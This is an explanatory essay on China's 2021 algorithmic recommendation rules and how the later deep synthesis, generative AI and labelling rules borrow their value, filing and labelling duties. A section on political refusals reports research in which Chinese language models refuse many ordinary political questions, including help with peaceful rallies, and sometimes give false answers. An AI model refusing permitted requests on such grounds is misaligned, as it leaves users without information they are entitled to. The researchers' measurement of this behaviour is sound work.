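# China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions as a Template for Later Chinese AI Regulation

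## The three sets of rules and what passed between them

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions are China's first binding rules devoted to algorithms. Four government bodies signed them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to software that picks posts for a social media feed, ranks search results or assigns meal deliveries to couriers. Companies that run such software must promote officially approved values. Those whose services can sway the public must also file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator and carry out a security assessment.

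The same three duties appear in China's rules on synthetic media, signed in 2022, and on generative AI, issued in 2023. The 2021 Provisions therefore look like a template for the later rules, but the later drafters reworded some clauses, referred back to others, and dropped a few that had responded to public anger.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules. It dates from 2014, and its central job has always been to control online content, according to Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Over time the agency added cybersecurity and data policy to its remit. Unusually, it sits inside the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also acts as an arm of the government.

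All three sets are departmental rules, which are binding and issued by ministries or agencies. They rank below laws, passed by the national legislature, and administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. In the full translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), Article 1 lists three laws and one administrative regulation as the basis of the 2021 Provisions, and under Article 2 any conflicting law or administrative regulation prevails. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is small for companies of this size.

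AI regulation in China has largely stayed at this level. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview from April 2026 (解, 任 and 周, 2026), describes a system of departmental rules and lesser "normative documents" under general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### Three sets in under two years

The CAC alone published a draft of the 2021 Provisions in August 2021. Three other bodies joined it in issuing the final text: the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications; and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer matters.

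The CAC and the first two of those ministries signed the next set of rules, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is a Chinese coinage for AI-generated or AI-edited content. Regulators had been talking about deepfakes until the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed the milder term in 2020. Sheehan suggests that the term's broad definition could have helped to widen the rules beyond face-swapping, which may be more than Tencent wanted. The rules cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and they bind both the services that use the technology and the companies that supply it to them.

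OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the signing. The official Chinese text of the new rules, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), already covered it by including question-and-answer dialogue in its definition of deep synthesis. Companies read the rules that way too. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services and referred their developers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

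*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), an earlier Carnegie paper, explains why CAC officials thought the existing rules inadequate and wrote new ones. They had designed the Deep Synthesis Provisions around deepfakes. A label helps a viewer who might mistake a fake video for a real one, but it does much less to address concerns about text from a general-purpose chatbot. The provisions also covered only services delivered over the internet, which left out generative AI running offline.

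The CAC published a draft in April 2023. Seven bodies issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. The market regulator was not among the issuers this time, but the state planning commission, the ministries of education and of science and technology, and the broadcasting regulator had joined. The draft would have required providers to ensure that training data and output were true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. The final version, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is softer and requires providers to take effective measures to increase accuracy. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without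 offering it to that public.

### The public-opinion trigger

Articles 24 and 27 of the 2021 Provisions require algorithm filing and security assessment only for services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments already used this wording.

The 2021 Provisions do not define the trigger, "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", and give no minimum number of users or list of services. Article 23 makes the meaning slightly less clear by also using the phrase as one of several factors for grading services, along with the type of content, the number of users and the importance of the data. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures repeat the trigger without defining it.

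Toutiao, a ByteDance app that chooses news stories for each reader by algorithm, is an easy case. It had become the most popular news app in China by 2016, and the party's quarrel with it set the 2021 Provisions in motion. An app that recommends parenting tips is much harder to place, because it carries little news and it is not obvious whom it could mobilise. Yet such apps were among the first filings that the CAC made public, in August 2022, and Sheehan reports that many companies were unsure at first which applications the rules covered. A cautious company has good reason to file anyway, because under Article 31 it can face a warning and eventually a fine for failing to file when required, and there is no penalty for filing needlessly.

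### What the 2021 Provisions contain

The 2021 Provisions have 35 articles in six chapters. Chapter I (Articles 1 to 5) sets out their purpose and scope and divides the work among agencies. Article 2, the chapter's most important clause for later regulation, lists five types of algorithm: "generative or synthetic", personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making.

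The generative type comes first in that list. It was already in the August 2021 draft, which was published well over a year before ChatGPT and is available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). Article 23 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions later used the same Chinese phrase, 生成合成类, to define deep synthesis. So the later rules regulate more closely something that the 2021 Provisions already covered, though only two articles in the 2021 text deal specifically with generated content, one on labelling and one on fake news.

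Chapter II (Articles 6 to 15) governs what services show people. It opens by requiring providers to uphold and spread officially approved values. Providers must also manually shape front pages and trending-search lists. They must not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, fake likes, or manipulate rankings. Article 15, on unfair competition, was not in the draft.

Chapter III (Articles 16 to 22) contains the protections for individuals. Users may switch off personalised recommendation and delete the tags a service uses to profile them. Separate clauses cover minors, the elderly, workers and shoppers.

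Chapter IV (Articles 23 to 30) covers supervision through algorithm filing, security assessment and inspection. Chapter V (Articles 31 to 33) sets out the penalties. A company that fails to file its algorithm or to let users turn off recommendations can be fined under Article 31. Article 32 prescribes no fine for breaches of the value requirement, the worker clause, the pricing clause or the duty of security assessment, and refers officials to other applicable laws and rules. Chapter VI (Articles 34 and 35) states who interprets the provisions and when they take effect.

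### What the later drafters kept and what they dropped

The table compares the main clauses of the 2021 Provisions with their counterparts. "Restated" means the drafters repeated the duty in new words. "By reference" means they cited an earlier set of rules without repeating its content.

| Subject | 2021 Provisions | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value requirement | Art. 6 | Art. 4, restated | Art. 4(1), restated |
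| Algorithm filing | Art. 24 | Art. 19, by reference to the 2021 Provisions | Art. 17, by reference to the 2021 Provisions |
| Security assessment | Art. 27 | Arts. 15 and 20, restated and extended | Art. 17, restated |
| Labelling | Art. 9 | Arts. 16–18, restated and extended | Art. 12, by reference to the Deep Synthesis Provisions |
| Complaints channel | Art. 22 | Art. 12, restated | Art. 15, restated |
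| Unfair competition | Art. 15 | None | Art. 4(3), restated |
| Protection of minors | Art. 18 | None | Art. 10, restated more narrowly |
| Right to switch off | Art. 17 | None | None |
| Worker protection | Art. 20 | None | None |
| Unfair price differences | Art. 21 | None | None |

Filing is the only tool that both later sets of rules take directly from the 2021 Provisions. Readers who rely on English can miss this because AGORA's translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) omits the name of the 2021 Provisions from Article 19, although the Chinese original includes it. The cross-reference means that if the CAC changed the filing procedure in the 2021 Provisions, the procedure for chatbots and face-swapping apps would change too. For security assessment, all three texts refer providers to "relevant" state provisions elsewhere,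 so the 2021 Provisions also rely on other rules for this.

The last three rows are blank for both later sets because neither has a full equivalent. The closest the Interim Measures come to the off switch in Article 17 is a right to see, correct or delete one's personal information. They require providers to prevent discrimination by race, sex, age, health and other traits, but not differences in price. The August 2021 draft of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions had forbidden "discriminatory or biased user tags", but Toner and colleagues note that the final text left those words out. Two years later, the Interim Measures included a broader version of that ban.

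The most likely reason for the omissions is that chatbots do not push a feed that users could turn off, and in 2023 they did not usually dispatch couriers or set hotel prices. The omissions did not repeal the earlier rules, so a shopping platform that adds a chatbot must still follow Article 21 when its algorithms set prices.

### The delivery-worker clause

Article 20 requires providers that dispatch workers by algorithm to protect those workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and hours. This looks out of place in rules from a regulator of online content. To explain clauses like this one, Sheehan used a method he calls reverse engineering, in which he breaks the finished regulation into its terms and requirements and traces each one to its source.

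On the way back each requirement passes through what he calls a policy funnel, which has four layers:

- real-world roots, meaning the events and conditions that create a demand for rules
- the outlook of Xi Jinping and the ideology of the party
- a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue over the problem
- the party and state bureaucracies that write the final text

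He is careful to add that the layers are porous and that proposals bounce between them.

The delivery-worker clause passed through all four. By 2020 about 6 million couriers worked in a market that two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, almost entirely controlled. The companies' algorithms set delivery times so short that couriers ran red lights to meet them. Chinese sociologists had studied the problem for years, and in September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long exposé, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". The article spread widely, and state media joined in the criticism. The couriers' treatment also clashed with party doctrine and with Xi's push for "common prosperity", which became one of the forces behind the later crackdown on large platforms. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven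 agencies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. The CAC's draft, published in August, included a worker clause.

Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the worker clause, which is stronger evidence for this chain than a matching sequence of dates. Sheehan wrongly lists the clause among the additions made between the draft and the final version. It was already Article 17 in DigiChina's translation of the draft, and the final text only added explicit mention of pay and rest to the rights that platforms must protect. The price clause was also in the draft, so it cannot have resulted from the market regulator's later signature, though the clause on competition probably did.

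It is less certain how much couriers gained. An engineering manager at one of the platforms said that adjusting the delivery algorithm became a top priority, and Meituan said in its algorithm filing that it calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. But anecdotal reports still describe the work as exhausting and insecure.

Regulators are developing successors to the 2021 worker and price clauses separately from the rules on generative AI. In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, online travel and similar services. On 3 February it called in a large group of platforms to press them to apply the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). By May the agency was reporting progress on discriminatory order allocation, unfair pricing and excessive delivery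 penalties, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). The labour ministry went further in October 2026 with a 54-article draft, described in Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms*. The draft would require platforms to explain their algorithms to workers and to have a human review any decision to ban an account or stop sending someone work.

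### Labelling, from one sentence to a full set of measures

Sheehan repeatedly describes Chinese AI rules as targeted, or "vertical", and iterative. Each set deals with one family of applications, whereas the European Union's AI Act tries to cover the whole technology at once. When a rule proves inadequate, regulators issue another that patches or extends it, and labelling is probably the clearest example.

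The CAC first required labels on generated material in November 2019, in rules on online audio and video that followed an outcry over a face-swapping app. Article 9 of the 2021 Provisions then required services that distribute content to label any unlabeled generated material they find before letting it spread further. The article doesn't specify what the label should look like, and it places no duty on whoever made the material.

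The Deep Synthesis Provisions moved the labeling duty to the point of creation. Article 16 requires providers to attach a technical mark that does not interfere with use of the content. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, and lists the services concerned, including chatbots, imitation voices, face swaps and immersive scenes. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove the mark or the label. Article 12 of the Interim Measures simply requires providers to label images, video and other content in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

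In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued detailed labelling rules, the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. These Labelling Measures distinguish explicit labels, which users can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's metadata and record who produced it. They also specify how platforms must carry out the distributor's duty from 2021. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded content and add a notice that the content is synthetic if the metadata shows this, that it "may be" synthetic if only the uploader declares it, or that it is "suspected" to be synthetic if the platform only detects traces of generation. Providers must also submit material on their labelling during algorithm filing and security assessment, two of the main tools.

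More than three years after the 2021 Provisions took effect, the CAC was still building on them. Article 1 of the Labelling Measures cites them, together with both later sets of rules, as a legal basis, and Article 2 uses all three to define the Measures' scope.

### Have the 2021 Provisions changed?

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions have apparently not been amended. The April 2026 overview by 解 and colleagues lists them as in force since March 2022 and mentions no amendment. However, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, one of the Provisions' stated bases, on 28 October 2025. 金 (2026) reports in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* that since 1 January 2026 the law has contained an article on AI that combines support for research with ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

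Another of those bases, the State Council's general regulation on internet information services, may undergo a larger change. On 3 July 2026 the CAC opened a second round of public comment on a rewrite that would expand it from 27 articles to 94 and combine two decades of piecemeal platform rules into one framework, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). Article 3 of the draft includes "core socialist values", and Article 26 would prohibit anyone from disrupting the order of online services by means that include algorithmic recommendation and deleting or blocking posts (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). Comments closed on 2 August 2026. If the State Council adopts something close to this draft, the CAC will have to check its departmental rules, including the 2021 Provisions, against it.

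## Value requirements: from news feeds to chatbot answers

The duty to promote approved values grew out of the Communist Party's quarrel with Toutiao, the ByteDance news app. In December 2016 the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform. Its algorithm matched readers with whatever interested them, vulgar or not, and he did not think the company should instil values in anyone. He also said Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year Xi Jinping had demanded that official media serve the party, and Zhang probably believed that this did not apply to his app.

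The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied on 23 December with an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. According to Sheehan, the newspaper's website then attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017, starting with an article titled "Algorithms Cannot Be Allowed to Decide Content". That December, the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers over its vulgar content and its lack of a permit to run a news platform. Two days later, Toutiao replaced its "Society" channel with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's slogans, and made it the default feed.

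That did not satisfy the regulators. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, used for sharing jokes. Zhang apologised publicly and promised to align his algorithms with national values.

Some of the complaints were reasonable. State television had accused Toutiao of showing users shady medical advertisements, and an employee of a different news app told Sheehan that their team put more sexual content into feeds whenever user numbers dipped. But Sheehan thinks the main issue was who chose the news. Since 1949 the party had always been able to find whoever had given a story prominence and hold that person responsible, but Toutiao used software to choose which stories to feature.

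### The 2019 rules on "positive" content

The CAC first wrote this concern into general rules in December 2019, two years before the 2021 Provisions. Those rules, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, sort online material into positive, negative and illegal. They require platforms to use personalisation algorithms to "actively present" the positive kind, to resist the negative and to keep out the illegal. Platforms must also intervene manually to make lists of hot topics and top searches show politically desirable content.

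The value language in the 2021 Provisions was therefore not new. Article 9 even refers platforms to the older rules for handling information that is harmful but not illegal. The 2021 Provisions added more detail about the algorithms themselves, such as what a platform may record about a user's interests.

### How the wording changed

Two official phrases recur in these clauses. The "Core Socialist Values" are twelve values that the party adopted in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony as goals for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for individuals. "Mainstream value orientations" is vaguer. The 2021 Provisions do not define it, but in practice it means roughly what the party and its media are promoting at the time.

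The table sets out the clauses in order. The English wording of the 2021 Provisions comes from Toner and colleagues.

| Clause | Key wording | Who owes the duty | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Provisions, Art. 1 | "carry forward the Socialist core value view" | Nobody; it states a purpose | The rules as a whole |
| 2021 Provisions, Art. 6 | "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" | Recommendation providers | The service |
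| 2021 Provisions, Art. 11 | "vigorously present" information that fits those orientations | Recommendation providers | Ranking and display: front pages, hot searches, topic lists, pop-ups |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions, Art. 4 | adhere to the "correct political direction" | Deep synthesis providers | The service |
| Generative AI draft, April 2023, Art. 4 | content "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values" | Providers | Every output |
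| Interim Measures, Art. 4(1) | "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" | Providers and users | Provision and use of the service |

The drafters rewrote the clause in each later regulation. The Deep Synthesis Provisions drop the terms "positive energy" and "mainstream" from Article 6 and add political direction and the guidance of public opinion. Both clauses call for technology to develop 向上向善, roughly "upward and toward the good".

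The 2021 and 2022 rules mentioned the Core Socialist Values only in Article 1, among their stated purposes, where they were not binding. In 2023 the drafters also moved the values to Article 4, among the duties.

The strictest wording appeared in the April 2023 draft, available in English as the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). It applied the duty to the content itself, so read literally, it would have required even a chatbot's recipes to reflect the Core Socialist Values. The draft also gave companies three months to stop a model from repeating a forbidden output, by retraining it or taking similar steps.

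In the final version, which AGORA reproduces in English, "reflect" became "uphold", and the duty now applies to providing and using the service rather than to the content. A company can plausibly uphold values through its procedures even if one answer does not reflect them. Article 14 still requires retraining but sets no deadline, and Article 5 only encourages "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content. The firm part of Article 4(1) is the list after its opening phrase, which prohibits content such as incitement to subversion, separatism and ethnic hatred.

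The final text did keep a large change in who is responsible for content. The 2019 rules set separate duties for content producers and for the platforms that carry their content, and a recommendation service is normally a platform. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes generative AI providers responsible as producers. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, describe this as a first in Chinese regulation. They cite critics who find it too onerous for a company to carry both sets of duties, but defend the rule, arguing that the provider's training and fine-tuning shape each answer even though a user writes the prompt. They are less comfortable with the position of users, who share the duties in Article 4 but face no direct liability under that article.

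### A hot-search list and a chatbot

If a local protest climbs to third place on a platform's list of hot searches, staff can push it down and lift an approved story above it, because Article 11 requires platforms to have a mechanism for manual intervention. Article 10 forbids platforms to record illegal or harmful keywords among a user's interests and recommend posts based on them. Article 9 requires a database of features that identify such material. Article 14 forbids platforms to manipulate hot searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision, so they can intervene mainly in the direction officials want.

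Article 31 of the 2021 Provisions sets fines for breaches of the rules on the database and user tags, but not for breaches of Article 6 or Article 11. Officials must therefore use rules outside the Provisions to penalize a platform whose front page promotes the wrong values.

Thousands of people may ask a chatbot about the same protest in different words, and the model composes a new answer each time, so the company cannot approve the answers in advance. It can filter the training data, fine-tune the model on examples that staff have reviewed, screen questions and answers for banned terms, and then test a sample of answers to estimate how often the model still gives unacceptable ones.

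The Deep Synthesis Provisions had already moved some way towards this. Article 10 requires providers to review both what users type in and what the system produces, by software or by hand. It also copies the 2021 sentence on the database character for character and adds a duty to keep logs. The Interim Measures omit the database sentence, but the database reappears in the technical standards as a keyword library.

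### How standards made the clause measurable

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had the job of turning Article 4 into numerical limits. In October 2023 it published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. Under this draft, companies would have had to blacklist any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" information. In a manual check of the training data, at most 4% of samples could be objectionable. At least 90% of sampled answers would have had to be acceptable.

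The final document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), appeared in February 2024. It replaced the blacklist with checks before and after collection, but kept the 5% limit and the pass marks. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) uses the same approach and the same pass marks. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025.

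| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Generated answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

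An acceptable answer is one that contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups. The first group is content that "violates the socialist core values concept", and it has eight entries:

- subversion of state power
- harm to national security or the national image
- separatism
- terrorism or extremism
- ethnic hatred
- violence, obscenity or pornography
- false and harmful information
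- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and failures in sensitive uses such as medical advice. The first group does not measure whether an answer promotes harmony or friendliness. The committee made the prohibitions in Article 4(1) measurable but largely left out the promotion of values. The 2024 document includes an instruction for providers to guide models towards "positive" content, which the 2025 standard omits.

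The limit on refusals is probably the cleverest part of the scheme, because it prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that declines to discuss China at all. The model may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions sampled from a bank of questions it should answer. This bank must cover China's political system, image, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The model's answers must still avoid the listed risks, so the company has a reason to train it to answer safely as well as to refuse.

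A model can reach the 90% mark for answers despite failing many political questions. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 in all. If a random sample of 1,000 contains them in the same proportion, about 200 questions concern core values. A model that failed half of these and made no other mistakes would still score 90%. The refusal test partly makes up for this, and the authorities also run their own tests before a model is released.

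The 2025 standard is softer in form than its predecessor. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. It keeps the 90% mark in its main text but puts the pass marks for training data and refusals in an appendix "for reference". But it adds a requirement that question banks cover every language a service supports. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, notes in its introduction that it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

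### Political refusals in Chinese models

Tests by outside researchers give some idea of how these models behave. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia and events censored on social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, testing some models in 2023 and others in 2025.

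With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were also wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM.

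Pan and Xu then looked for explanations other than regulation. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, the language of the prompt should matter a great deal. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect.

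This is suggestive, but the comparison over time includes only one early model. A model trained mostly on censored Chinese text may also reproduce the patterns of that text in English. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

There is also evidence that training data affects answers independently of regulation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's position when researchers questioned them in Chinese than in English. American companies built both models, so the Interim Measures are an unlikely cause. The Chinese text in their training data is a more likely explanation.

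In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same request, changing only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. General caution cannot easily explain this difference, because the requested activity was identical. In a second experiment, they varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Refusals depended more on the potential for collective action than on the political side, and the models resisted helping even with peaceful pro-government rallies.

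The design shows which political distinctions a model makes, but not how it learned them. Liu and colleagues point out that a model's country of origin combines the effects of regulation, training data, architecture and the developer's choices. They also found that average differences between countries depended heavily on which models they included.

### Whether the clauses are boilerplate

A sceptic could dismiss the value requirement as party language that Chinese officials put into any regulation. The 2021 Provisions neither define the values nor set a fine for ignoring them, and companies already had strong reasons to censor before the clause existed. Chinese authorities suspended downloads of Toutiao for three weeks in 2018, before the country had any dedicated rules on algorithms.

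The objection is right about Article 1, which imposes no duty. It is weaker against Article 11, which names the parts of the screen where approved content must appear, and weaker still for chatbots, where companies must build question banks and meet pass marks. Regulators have also targeted the models. According to the CAC's account, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources during a campaign from April to July 2025, and companies including 360 improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content.

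In the standards, "Core Socialist Values" is a heading for a list of prohibited content, and the CAC could have required the same tests under a different heading. The experiments by Liu and colleagues fit this reading. A model meant to promote official values would have little reason to refuse to help with a peaceful pro-government rally, but a company worried about "social mobilization", the other half of the public-opinion trigger, might well want it to refuse.

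## Filing: the algorithm registry and its reuse

Providers of recommendation services that meet the public-opinion trigger must report their algorithms to the CAC through an online system, the algorithm registry. This kind of report is called 备案 (bei'an), which means placing something on record. It differs from a permit (许可), which Article 13 of the 2021 Provisions requires for online news services.

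### Two weeks to file, six weeks to answer

Under Article 24, as translated by Toner and colleagues, the operator of a service that meets the trigger must file within 10 working days of launching it. The filing must include the operator's name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the operator proposes to make public. If the papers are complete, Article 25 gives the national or provincial CAC office 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. A service could therefore run for eight weeks without a number and still comply.

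Under Article 25, officials can refuse a filing only if its materials are incomplete, and they must explain the refusal within the same 30 working days. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise infers from the timetable that the drafters intended a simple registration after launch. The text supports that reading, since nothing in Articles 24 to 26 requires a company to wait for an answer before launching.

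Once the operator has its filing number, Article 26 requires it to show the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public entry. It must report any change to the filed information within 10 working days. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing.

Under Article 33, if a company conceals facts or submits false documents, officials cancel its filing and issue a warning or a public criticism. In serious cases they also suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. For a news app, the suspension would do far more harm than the fine. Officials also cancel the filings of companies that shut down without notice or lose their business licence for serious violations.

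Filing can take longer than the text suggests. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a law firm's guide for companies with generative AI products, warns that filing may take more than two months because of revisions and resubmissions. CAC staff also have to approve the company manually before it can enter any information about its algorithm. At that stage, the company must upload a table that names the department responsible for algorithm security and lists its internal policies, including penalties for staff who break them.

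### What Weibo filed

The CAC published the first 30 entries in August 2022. They included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and each entry usually filled a single page with six short answers. One covered the hot-search list on Weibo, a large social media platform. As Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, report, Weibo described its ranking in roughly these terms:

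hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could essentially have guessed this. The formula does not show how Weibo measures each kind of popularity or sets the coefficient. It also does not show when staff move a topic up or down, although Article 11 requires Weibo to have a mechanism for doing so.

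The entries are thin partly because each company drafts and submits its own public text. Zhong Lun advises clients to follow industry standards and leave trade secrets out of the text.

The CAC collects much more than it publishes. Sheehan and Du worked this out from a user manual on the registry's website, with screenshots of the forms. On one page, companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset they used to train the algorithm and give the source of the data. They must also declare whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another page, they upload the self-assessment report as a PDF, which the public cannot see. The manual gives only the titles of some other pages, such as "Algorithm Strategy".

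Article 24 does not mention datasets or biometrics, but its list ends with "other such information", which lets the CAC add to the form without amending the Provisions.

Sheehan and Du conclude that filing apparently does not give the government direct access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it did. They say that further reporting supports this conclusion. The CAC therefore has Weibo's description of the hot-search algorithm but cannot check it against the software from the filing alone. Officials could ask for more in a particular case, because Article 28 obliges companies to give inspectors technical and data support.

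Companies file each algorithm separately, so a single app can need several entries. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app, covering personalised recommendation, content filtering and other functions. Some of the filed algorithms are censorship tools, which companies describe as identifying security risks and disposing of illegal content.

### Websites, blockchains and New York City

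Chinese authorities keep such records for construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. Record-keeping for online services began with non-commercial websites, while commercial ones needed a licence. The bureau that later became the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran that system. The CAC set up its first comparable registry in 2019, for blockchain services.

The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found dates from 2016. A student had died after a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu, China's main search engine. At a forum on the case, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry that would include Baidu's search algorithm. Without one, he argued, neither regulators nor the public could know whether Baidu had tampered with results for money. In 2019 he also called for companies to disclose their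 algorithms to the public.

While the CAC was consulting experts on the 2021 Provisions, one of them pointed to New York City's new directory of algorithms used by city agencies. One entry described a model that assessed teachers by comparing their pupils' results with projections based on poverty, disability and earlier achievement. The directory gave each algorithm's purpose, basic workings and sometimes its data, much as the public entries in China's registry do, although China's registry covers companies rather than public agencies.

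The CAC already ran a blockchain registry, which is probably the best explanation for the algorithm registry's basic form. It explains the public descriptions less well, because earlier Chinese registries had not included them. New York or Liu may have inspired those descriptions, though Sheehan presents both only as possible influences.

### One procedure for three sets of rules

Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers that meet the trigger to make, amend and cancel filings "按照《互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定》" (in accordance with the 2021 Provisions), and contains no filing procedure of its own. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to the 2021 Provisions in the same way.

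Both articles therefore adopt the deadline of 10 working days after launch. But Zhong Lun tells clients that the Interim Measures require them to finish algorithm filing before launching a product. Article 17 does not say this, but the advice is prudent because app stores check for the filing.

Article 19 makes one addition, extending filing to "technical supporters", the companies that supply deep synthesis technology to others. The clause on supporters does not repeat the public-opinion trigger, but 解 and colleagues read the trigger as applying to supporters too. The CAC then gave supporters a separate process in the registry.

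According to Bit Wise, Baidu has filed its ERNIE model twice, once as a service provider for its consumer app and website and once as a technical supporter for products it sells to businesses. Zhong Lun explains that a company buying such technology to offer its own service must file as a provider whether or not its supplier has filed. A travel company that offers its customers a chatbot built on Baidu's technology therefore cannot rely on either of Baidu's filings. A provider describes its product and what it does, while a supporter describes its plan for technical support, so the CAC learns about both the model and the services built on it.

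### App stores as gatekeepers

Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires app stores to verify that deep synthesis apps have completed their security assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. These duties were the background to the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT apps in July 2023.

A developer following Article 24 would launch first and file within two weeks, but a store following Article 13 may not let an unfiled app launch. For mobile apps, this has turned a post-launch filing into something close to an entry requirement, without the CAC having to inspect each app itself.

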